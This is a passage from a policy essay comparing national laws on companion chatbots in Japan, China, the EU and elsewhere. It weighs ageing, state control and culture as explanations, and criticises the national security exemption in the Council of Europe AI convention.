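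An ageing population could push a government towards leniency, because it increases the demand for robot carers, or towards strictness, because it increases the number of people whom a charming machine could exploit. About 29 per cent of Japan's people are 65 or older, compared with roughly 22 per cent in the EU, 20 per cent in South Korea, 18 per cent in the United States and 16 per cent in China. The strictness of their laws does not consistently follow age. Japan, the oldest, has the most lenient law and China, the youngest, has the broadest, but the EU is older than South Korea and stricter. Ageing probably affects how much governments spend on care robots more than how they regulate chatbots.

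State control accounts for part of China's rules. The draft barred content that endangers national security or involves illegal religious activities (Rahmat Lim & Partners, *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI*, 2026). A party that censors newspapers would not ignore chatbots that talk privately with millions of people. But censorship does little to explain why users should be prompted to take a break after two hours. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) considers the draft a significant expansion from the earlier focus on content controls to a wider range of social harms.

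Chinese officials have also limited children's time on video games for years, most strictly since 2021, and the reminder looks like an extension of the same policy. This paternalism may reflect a cultural value, or it may just as easily be the habit of a government that faces few obstacles to regulating how people spend their free time. The laws alone are not enough to tell which, because both would produce the same rule.

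Culture may still influence the laws indirectly, such as by making the public more willing to accept certain rules. On this evidence, however, a country's recent scandals and its AI industry are better predictors of its law on companion chatbots than its religion or its cartoons.

### Who gains from national discretion?

If governments write their laws for such ordinary reasons, a treaty that defers to "national conditions" may protect governments more than cultures. A ministry can present an industrial subsidy or a surveillance programme as part of a national tradition, and the people who supposedly hold that tradition have little chance to object. The worry that governments use culture as an excuse also applies where nobody needs to mention culture.

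The Council of Europe's convention supports this criticism. Its widest exemptions are for national security and defence, which have no particular connection to how people in Norway or Japan regard machines. SecurityWeek observes that the convention binds governments more firmly than companies, except where governments can use the national security exemption. That exception is large because a government is most likely to want someone's private conversations for reasons it can describe as security.

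Defenders of national discretion reply that powerful countries and companies would mostly write any uniform rules. The Paris Call makes this plausible, since the Canadian version lists only six governments and ten companies, all headquartered in G7 countries. If these companies helped write a single standard for chatbots, a care service in Sierra Leone would have had little influence on it.

Guterres also said in Barbados that global institutions still reflect the world of 1945. He called AI "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind" (allAfrica, 2026). At the same summit, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) adds that participants proposed regional pools of computer chips to give countries a basic level of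 computing power. The proposal addresses a problem that flexible wording does not. A government that has to buy every model from abroad can set its own rules for how chatbots should behave, but it may have no local product that follows them and little power to make a foreign supplier comply.

Both sides are right about different parts of an agreement. Small countries need a say in writing common standards, but a national security exemption doesn't give them one. A uniform ban on secret surveillance also doesn't oppress a small country's culture, even if a large country proposed it.

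It also matters whether a country uses its discretion to give people more protection or less. Under Article 22 of the convention, a party may always give people wider protection than the convention requires. If the older woman's country thinks three reminders a day are too few, it can demand ten. Under the security exemption, her government can give her less protection than the convention guarantees everyone else. A country with unusual values could use either provision, but only the exemption requires her to trust that the officials who invoke it are acting in her interest.
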